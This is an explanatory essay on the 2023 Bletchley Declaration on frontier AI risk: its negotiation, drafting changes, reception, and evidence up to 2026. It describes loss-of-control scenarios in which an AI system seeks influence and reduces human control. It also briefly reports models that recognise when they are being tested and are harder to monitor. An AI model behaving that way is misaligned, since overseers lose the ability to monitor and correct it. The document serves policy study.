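# The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and its claim that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm

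## How the summit came about and how its text was negotiated

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement about artificial intelligence that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November 2023. They met at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The declaration is a communiqué, a text that governments negotiate for a summit and that commits them politically but not legally. The UK government (2023), which hosted the summit, announced a "world-first agreement" and stressed that it included both the United States and China. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it does not define catastrophic harm or estimate how likely it is.

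### From GPT-4 to a summit

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 about 100 million people were using it each month. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. British ministers at first argued, in a white paper that same month, that specific rules for such models would be premature, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, instead called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training any model larger than GPT-4. One signatory of the letter, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, was running the British government's AI taskforce by the summer.

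On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of the three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI.

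Six days after the Downing Street meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the same three chief executives.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day of a meeting with President Biden in Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited the extinction statement that experts had published eight days earlier. Eight days is very little time to conceive a summit, so the statement probably gave Sunak a public justification for a plan that was already forming. The press release also referred to "likeminded allies" and did not suggest that China might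 be invited.

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

The organisers called the systems that worried them "frontier AI". The UK government's guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 would therefore fall behind it as stronger ones appeared. Officials also included some narrow systems, meaning AI for a single kind of task, if they had dangerous capabilities.

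In 2023 frontier AI mostly meant large language models such as GPT-4. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in millions or billions of documents, then train it further on smaller, carefully chosen data to steer its behaviour. They do not write out rules for what it will do. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for the summit, explained that the resulting model is a set of hundreds of billions of numbers that its developers cannot interpret. Users often find abilities in a released model that its developers did not foresee.

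Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal seeks help with a cyberattack or a terrorist seeks help with a biological weapon. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Officials described two ways this could happen. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or better than human staff, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or too risky, even if no system resists. In the other, an AI system acts to increase its own influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and enough capability to overcome countermeasures.

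Someone could instruct an AI system to reduce human control, but the harder case involves alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers cannot express most human aims in code, so they train a model to score well on measures that only approximate those aims. The model may then learn a goal that nobody intended. Many such goals are easier to reach if people cannot interfere, so a sufficiently capable system might reduce human control without being instructed to. By 2023, researchers had seen unintended goals in laboratory systems, but they had not seen a system capable enough to make such goals dangerous on this scale.

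### Why the summit left other harms aside

The guide limited the summit's main business to misuse and loss of control. Officials acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, entrench discrimination and automate jobs on a large scale, but argued that these problems were best left to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on them. They named the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, whose work they did not want to duplicate. A two-day meeting of around 100 people could not cover everything, and the most extreme risks had no forum of their own.

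This division of labour has two problems. First, nine of the countries at Bletchley (China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates) were not members of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, as analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. They therefore had no seat in three of the four forums on the British list. Second, officials observed in the discussion paper that a discriminatory model can be seen as a kind of alignment failure, because it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. On that view, bias and loss of control have a common technical root, and sending them to separate meetings is a choice about severity and diplomatic convenience.

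By late October, the organisers had widened the summit's scope slightly and were promising some discussion of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety as well, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). CSIS lists the spread of AI through society as one of four risk topics that delegates discussed.

### The October papers

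The government published three papers on AI risk in the week before the summit. All three make more cautious claims about catastrophe than the extinction statement does, and none gives a probability of catastrophe.

The main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, uses the phrase "hypothetical and hotly disputed" at the end of its section on loss of control. Officials reasoned that loss of control would be catastrophic only if AI systems were given or gained some control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones, and they applied the phrase to that risk, not to misuse. They reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility that could be permanent. The AI agents of the day, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, often got stuck in loops. Officials also found experts divided on biological weapons,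 and noted that studies had not yet tested whether a chatbot gave an attacker more help than an ordinary web search. Eight outside reviewers, including Bengio, commented on the paper, which did not represent government policy.

Civil servants at the Government Office for Science wrote the second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts. They concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that many experts considered one highly unlikely. Such a threat would require a system that outpaced efforts to contain it, gained control of critical systems and avoided being switched off. Expert estimates for the arrival of human-level general AI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some experts thought it would never arrive. The civil servants also pointed out that many of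 the people who said such AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. That is a reason to discount the chief executives' forecasts somewhat, though Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks.

The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments and looked only about 18 months ahead. Its analysts expected AI to amplify existing threats more than create new ones. They judged it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, and expected the need for physical materials to remain a barrier to sophisticated terrorist attacks. Their scale of probability terms equates "highly unlikely" with 10 to 20 per cent. That figure should not be applied to the existential threat in the second paper, because the civil servants were reporting other people's opinions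 there and later described the same risk as having "very low likelihood".

Sunak presented the papers on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the extinction statement in full, then told listeners that this was no reason to lose sleep. He said total loss of control was among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", but the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act. He also announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models that was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and promised to "push hard" for the first international statement on the nature of the risks.

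### Drafting the text

The statement was almost finished by then. Sunak had appointed two representatives to prepare the summit, Jonathan Black, a senior civil servant, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. From early September they talked to other governments and to the leading AI companies. Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks before a short handover. He later recalled having to learn that neither countries nor companies negotiate over AI separately from other issues. The big technology firms, for instance, were unhappy about Britain's online safety bill, which was going through Parliament at the same time.

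Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg that a draft communiqué of 16 October, which British officials had circulated to participants, already contained the warning of catastrophic harm. Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before delegates arrived, and one person familiar with the talks said the text was close to final. The warning was therefore in the draft before the public saw the October papers, although the Government Office for Science had finished gathering its evidence in September.

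The European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and it wanted any common approach to fit the EU's own legislation, including on misuse in cyberattacks and on loss of control. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, a binding law, so it had an obvious interest in a communiqué that would not conflict with it. Neither request looks hard to grant. The first matches almost word for word the second of the five objectives Britain had published for the summit, and the risks the Commission singled out were already within the scope Britain had set.

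British officials proposed follow-up meetings every six months and an annual report on the science of AI safety, written by a panel of academics whom the participating countries would nominate. The panel would summarise existing research, not conduct its own. Sunak compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in his speech, and its report became the International AI Safety Report.

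### The invitation to China

In June the summit was planned for "likeminded allies", but by September the guest list included China. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", as VOA reported in *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Sunak's team believed that an agreement without China would mean much less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Earlier, at a workshop that GovAI describes in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, several participants had argued for inviting China. They saw a possibly brief chance to include a country that the OECD and the G7 leave out. They thought China's AI policy could still be influenced and that Beijing would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun drafting without it. One participant opposed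 the invitation.

The invitation to China came at an awkward time. British police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of several security rows The Independent mentioned in its report of the invitation. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", as quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, and pointed to Britain's decision in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) records that other Conservatives were uneasy too. Sunak replied in the October speech that a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Truss's objection is a good reason not to share technology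 or test results with Beijing, but a much weaker reason not to sign a joint statement of risks, which gives China nothing it could use for state control.

South China Morning Post's *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* noted that in the last week before the summit, Sunak still could not guarantee that anyone from China would come. China did send a delegation, led by Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology.

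China's reasons for attending are harder to establish and must partly be inferred. Status was plainly one of them. In September, the state newspaper China Daily's editorial *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) objected to anything less than a full role for China. Chinese commentators in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) treated the invitation as proof that nobody could govern AI without China, but doubted that the summit would achieve much.

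Clifford adds two further reasons in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview from a few months after the summit. The first is that Chinese and Western concerns overlapped. On a visit to Beijing before the summit, the British team found itself "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI listed much the same dangers as Western safety researchers did, including AI systems that copy themselves autonomously. The second is that China was keen for its academics and companies to attend.

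The second reason is China's weakness at the time. American export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working in 2023, and in Clifford's judgement China "felt very behind". A country that believes it is losing a race has more reason to talk about rules. By the time of the interview, Huawei's chips had improved and Chinese confidence was returning. Clifford was unsure that Britain would have secured even the declaration if the summit had taken place the following May. This is a negotiator's guess about another country's motives, and it makes the British decision to move quickly look good. The GovAI participants had also expected the opportunity to be brief, but because they thought China's policy would harden regardless of the state of its chips.

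### A thin layer and a thick one

Clifford describes Bletchley as two negotiations at once. One sought a global layer of agreement, which the British team had said publicly from the start it expected to be thin. The other was among Western countries, where the layer was "quite thick and getting thicker".

The arrangements at Bletchley followed the same pattern. Chinese officials attended on both days, but the South China Morning Post reported that the hosts did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks. China joined in describing the danger, but it was not part of the smaller group of mostly Western governments that discussed what to do about it and reached an understanding with AI companies on 2 November about testing their models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out that understanding.

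The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested to Clifford that this made Bletchley an easy case, because governments can readily agree that a new technology matters but find it harder to agree on limits. Clifford thought that was fair. He defended the thin layer of agreement by saying that it had "captured something in writing" while China was willing to agree to it, and that diplomats could return to those words when the balance of power had shifted.

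## What the declaration claims and how it was received

The warning that Clifford wanted in writing is the declaration's fourth paragraph, which is six sentences long. The first three paragraphs cover the benefits of AI and everyday risks such as bias and loss of privacy.

### The paragraph on frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration states flatly that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. It then says, more cautiously, that "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse and loss of control were the summit's two main subjects.

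The declaration gives one reason for concern: the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This reason rests on how little is known about the technology and doesn't depend on any damage already done. If developers cannot foresee what a model will be able to do, they cannot rule out a harmful ability before it appears. The same ignorance makes it hard to say that harm is likely, and the declaration does not say so. Its examples of special concern are cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, the last of which it says frontier AI may "amplify".

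The Bletchley Declaration says there is "potential" for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", stemming from the "most significant capabilities" of frontier AI models. People who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in three could both agree with that. The declaration gives no date for such harm, does not specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as catastrophic, and does not mention extinction.

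The declaration also leaves open whether the models of 2023 could already cause catastrophic harm. Its definition of frontier AI includes "today's most advanced models", but the "most significant capabilities" might be ones that nobody had built yet. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a Cambridge researcher who welcomed the text, read the claim as being about future developments and what could happen "if safety is not made a priority". His reading is sensible, but he added both qualifications himself.

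The claim that catastrophic harm is possible is weak, but the last sentence gives it some weight. In it, the governments affirm that a deeper understanding of these risks, and of actions to address them, is "especially urgent". They would hardly have written that if they all thought the danger negligible. They do not, however, call any particular action urgent.

### From the draft to the final wording

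The draft of 16 October was blunter than the text the UK government published on 1 November. Milligan and Deutsch quoted enough of the draft to allow a comparison.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where it comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
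| Weight of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| Loss of control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers' systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| General duty | AI "must be" safe and trustworthy | AI "should be" safe and trustworthy |

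The final text keeps the word "catastrophic" but does not contain "dangerous". Some of the edits may be stylistic. Because the declaration calls the capabilities "significant", it needed another adjective for the harm, and "serious" is if anything stronger than "significant".

The change to the line on loss of control matters more. The draft described a system that acts to gain influence for itself, the most disputed of the dangers British officials discussed in their October papers. The final phrase covers such a system but also a model that simply malfunctions, so a government that thought power-seeking AI was science fiction could still agree to it.

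Published accounts of the talks do not show who asked for the changes. Several parties had a motive, including the British, whose own officials had doubts. One small clue is that the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release issued with the declaration, still refers to "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", almost exactly as the draft did. Either the press release was based on an older version or the UK government still preferred the stronger adjective.

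### What governments promised and what they asked of developers

The governments agreed to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks of frontier AI and to develop their own policies to match, while acknowledging that national approaches "may differ". They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the text, including in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

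The declaration affirms that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluation. It encourages everyone involved to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. It does not require companies to test their models, publish the results or hold back models that fail.

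The declaration does not bind the governments that agreed to it. It has no procedure for ratification, no body to check compliance and no penalty, so BusinessLIVE's *The world awakes to dangers of AI* (2023) was wrong to call it "the first international treaty" on the dangers of AI. The official text lists only the countries "represented", and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that they "agreed to" it, although Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, spoke of an agreement "signed by attendees". New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, which brought the total to 29 countries and the EU.

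### Did they agree that AI threatens humanity?

The declaration warns that the strongest capabilities of frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. It does not extend this warning to AI in general or specify who would suffer the harm, and the word "humanity" does not occur in the text. A cyberattack that shut down one country's hospitals for a month could reasonably count as catastrophic without threatening the species. Yet one popular version of the news was that all these governments had agreed that AI is a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. BusinessLIVE reported that the United States, Britain, the EU and China all "know" that AI poses risks to humanity. The New York Times headline *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Harm* (2023) was much closer to what the governments agreed.

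Readers had some excuse for the stronger version. Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in full a week earlier. On the day of the declaration, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, said in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). But the other governments did not adopt these two leaders' views by agreeing to the text.

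The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* records opposite impressions among experts who had read the text. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought it focused too much on the distant risks of human-level general AI. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London was glad that attention had moved away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Both readings are possible because the declaration does not define the worst case, and that vagueness probably helped 28 countries to agree.

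### The case for a modest agreement

Supporters valued the range of countries that signed more than what the declaration said. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary whose authors include a member of the UN's new advisory body on AI, noted that headlines had focused on the "remarkable feat" of bringing China, the EU and the United States together. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that a list of countries including Kenya, the United States and China showed far more room for agreement than people usually assume. David Meyer's Fortune article *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (2023) argued that no one should expect firm commitments from the first text of its kind, especially one agreed between rivals with different legal systems.

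Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter calling for a pause, saw a different benefit. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* quotes him as saying that the quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms was "starting to melt away". He argued that those who fear loss of control had realised they need the others as allies to get any safety standards at all. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, gave this some support. She said the ministers in her closed session agreed that frontier risks were important, but also that they must deal with AI's effects on people's lives now.

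Sceptics could point out that the organisers released the communiqué at the start of the summit, as the Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) observed. This suggested that governments had reached the limit of their agreement before anyone arrived. Michael Kratsios, who had been US chief technology officer under President Trump, said it was "a huge mistake" to believe that China would do what it said. His objection has little force here, because China promised almost nothing that it could break. That is also the main weakness of the supporters' case, since governments can agree on a danger more easily when agreeing commits them to little. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted as much when he wrote that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps.

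### Campaigners who wanted extinction named

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper from the campaign group Control AI, graded the summit's possible outcomes in advance. For an outcome to be even "adequate", everyone attending had to acknowledge that continued frontier development poses a risk of extinction. They also had to agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems and to require proof of safety before anyone builds a very advanced one. The declaration meets none of these conditions.

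Miotti and Wasil point to a real gap in the declaration. The governments rely on evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result means little unless the tests cover every dangerous ability in every situation, and nobody has a complete list of these. Miotti and Wasil therefore wanted developers to show that a system is safe, as they must in the nuclear industry, instead of leaving auditors to show that it is not. They also proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one model. The cap would be 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT and one hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the executive order that President Biden signed the same week. Only one international laboratory could exceed it. PauseAI (2023), a group that protested outside Bletchley Park on the first day,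 demanded an immediate and indefinite halt to frontier development.

Clifford had already answered that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the summit. The evidence supported his position. After the cautious October papers, a joint statement naming extinction would have claimed more than the host's scientists did. Requiring proof of safety also posed a practical problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who shared many of the campaigners' concerns, wrote that it is "exceptionally challenging" to establish safety guarantees for systems that can act freely in the open world. If nobody can provide such guarantees, a rule requiring them amounts to a ban. Miotti and Wasil would probably accept a ban, but few of the governments at Bletchley would have.

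The evidence is mixed on whether China would have agreed to stronger wording. In October, leading Chinese and Western scientists had met in England and jointly called for policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Meyer, citing the Financial Times, adds that several Chinese academics at the summit had endorsed a statement about AI's "existential risk to humanity" that called for stricter measures than the declaration contains, but notes that they did not speak for Beijing.

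### Harms that were already happening

A larger group of critics thought the summit focused on the wrong risks. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the British and American trade union federations, wrote to Sunak two days before it opened. They called the summit a "closed door event", too concerned with speculation about "remote" existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists their examples of present harm, which include workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants unfairly profiled by postcode, and authoritarian surveillance of people's faces and bodies.

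Harris made a related case in her London speech. She asked whether it is not "existential" for a pensioner when a faulty algorithm removes him from his health plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. This stretches a word that normally refers to humanity's survival to cover the ruin of one life, but her conclusion does not depend on that usage. She called the threats to humanity "profound" and said they demand global action, and she also asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk."

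Clifford, one of the organisers, responded by telling reporters that the summit "is not focused on long-term risk" but on "next year's models". The final text, which the letter-writers had not seen, also partly addresses their concerns. The governments list human rights, fairness, bias and privacy in its third paragraph among issues that are "critically important", and affirm "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them.

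The declaration acknowledges harms like that of a person wrongly refused a loan, perhaps by a fairly simple program, but its agenda covers only frontier AI. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that she objected to the emphasis on frontier models over powerful systems that had been in use for a decade and were "already doing real harms". The governments could fairly answer that other forums handle those systems, but the complaint about who was represented at the summit was harder to answer. The declaration states that civil society has a role in making AI safe, yet Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress protested that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation" at the summit.

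### The fight over open models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the whole premise. Three days before the summit, he accused the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. If their "fearmongering" succeeded, he wrote, regulation would eliminate open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and a few companies would control AI. LeCun had earlier told the Financial Times that these companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors.

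Andrew Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, offered a more constructive version. Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that governments should regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses AI, rather than the underlying models, because a general-purpose technology has far more good uses than bad ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he had told an Australian newspaper that licensing AI was a "colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. Both men signed Mozilla's milder *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which appeared around the time of the summit and collected more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories concede that criminals can abuse open models, but argue that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. One signatory was Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister of France, which had agreed to the declaration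 and was due to host the next in-person summit.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied that his company sought regulatory capture. He said he worried about present harms, misuse and how to control more advanced systems, and that it was better to discuss rules early than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". Both sides have commercial motives, so those motives do not settle the matter. Laws that burden open models would benefit closed developers and hurt Meta, which had released one of the largest open models.

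The disagreement is about how much harm the worst misuse could do. Platformer compares the case for openness to letting anyone buy a hammer and prosecuting those who hit people with it. That works because a single attacker with a hammer can do only limited damage before the police arrive. If one person with a model could help start an epidemic, punishment afterwards would do little to repair the harm, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. LeCun and Ng's case therefore depended on the risk of catastrophe being nonexistent or very remote, and they said it was. They disagreed with the declaration itself less than it appeared, since the governments proposed no licences and did not mention open models.

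### Objections to the word "frontier"

Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, criticised the term "frontier model" on the summit's first day, saying, "We should be more scientific, more rigorous with the language." The Washington Post noted that the term does not come from AI research. The declaration's definition supports his criticism because it compares models with "today's most advanced models" without specifying how to measure their capabilities. If "today" moves with the calendar, a model can drop out of the category while remaining just as capable of harm, but if it means November 2023, every later model as strong as GPT-4 will always qualify, however ordinary it has become. One researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* said it was still unclear after the summit what threshold makes a system dangerous.

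Defining frontier AI by a fixed computing threshold has its own problems. Critics of Biden's executive order called its threshold of 10^26 operations arbitrary, and computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A loose term that everyone understands is good enough for a statement of concern, but a law would need a better definition.

### Demands for binding rules

Peter Kyle, the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, thought Britain should already have been working on such a law. He argued that Sunak could not tell the public about risks "which could end our way of life" and then decline to "rush to take action". Nina Lloyd (2023) reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* that Kyle would instead require companies to notify the government before training models above a certain level of capability, and to carry out safety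 tests under independent oversight. A few months later he promised to replace the voluntary code with a statutory one and to make companies release their test data, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*.

Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, reached a similar judgement from the declaration's wording. He took the verb "encourage" as a sign that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he thought "very likely to be insufficient". He ranked the declaration below Biden's executive order, which used existing legal powers to impose binding requirements. Another academic, in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), said that Britain should start by regulating AI at home and should give less prominence to technology executives, whose financial interests disqualify them from regulating themselves.

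Sunak conceded at the end of the summit that binding rules would probably be necessary, but said governments could move faster without legislation for now, and pointed to the testing arrangement that companies had just accepted. Speed is a fair argument for starting with voluntary tests, but it does not explain why ministers could not prepare a law at the same time. But Kyle's criticism was really about British policy. China, the United States and the EU were never going to agree on enforceable rules in a few weeks, and the declaration did not prevent any of them from passing their own.

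## What the evidence since 2023 says about the claim

The governments at Bletchley agreed that catastrophe was possible but knew very little about how likely it was. At the summit, they arranged for scientists to review the research and for officials to test new models.

### Who gathers the evidence

Every country at the summit welcomed the idea of a report on the state of the science, and the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the scientists who write the report decide its content. China took part from the start, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the first panel.

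Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the summit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives in May 2023. The institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

The United States announced its own institute in the same week. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White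 House. The British institute is therefore the more useful public source.

The institutes can test unreleased models only if developers let them. On 2 November 2023, ten countries and the EU reached an understanding on testing with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the governments agreed to share results with other countries "where relevant". The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone. But the arrangement was voluntary, and the UK government's published list of participants includes neither China nor any Chinese developer.

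### What Bengio's scientists concluded

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) appeared in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. It reported that AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and society losing control of AI "could emerge" as capabilities advanced, but that researchers disputed how likely these were. The experts often disagreed because they had different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and whether that would work. They could therefore disagree about the risk of catastrophe even if they agreed on how a model behaved in the laboratory.

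The first full report, with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025. The experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the day were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity justified attention. The report also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may impose useless rules, but if they wait, they may act too late.

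In October 2025 Bengio's team published an update because models trained to reason through problems step by step had improved quickly. It covered new evidence that such models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because some could tell when researchers were testing them. Several developers had also added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

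The second full edition came out in February 2026, without the backing of the United States. Its experts still thought that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, although the systems were improving at relevant skills. The experts also still disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. Over the two years, the evidence on misuse had become more concrete, but the dispute over control had hardly narrowed. The edition predates the most relevant incidents, which took place that summer and autumn.

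### What would count as a catastrophe

The declaration sets no numerical threshold for harm, but OpenAI has since set one for its own purposes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company treats a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Many people would set the bar for "catastrophic" far higher, but with a number they can at least compare events against it.

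Passing a test shows only that a model can do something. For any harm to follow, someone has to use that ability or the model has to act on it unprompted, and most harm falls far short of catastrophe.

### Cyberattacks

The strongest test results are in hacking. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Such exercises usually contain a weakness planted for the attacker to find. Zero Energy's designers planted none and reviewed its security as a careful company would, so the models had to find a way in by themselves.

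OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests, so these results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

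The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. At the first rate the length almost triples in a year, and at the second it grows more than fivefold. In October 2023 British analysts had thought it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, a forecast that would have been a poor guide to 2026.

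There is less evidence about real attacks. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also told them that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

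A count like that is hard to interpret because victims and officials may have become better at spotting AI, and an attacker who uses AI might have succeeded without it. Still, the attack on the ministry did real harm, and people who depend on pensions and benefits would suffer badly from a long outage. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, has advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, but such an attack has yet to happen.

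### Biology

Before the summit, British officials had found no comparison of chatbots with web search. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, reported one in January 2024. They asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some using a chatbot and the internet and others using only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

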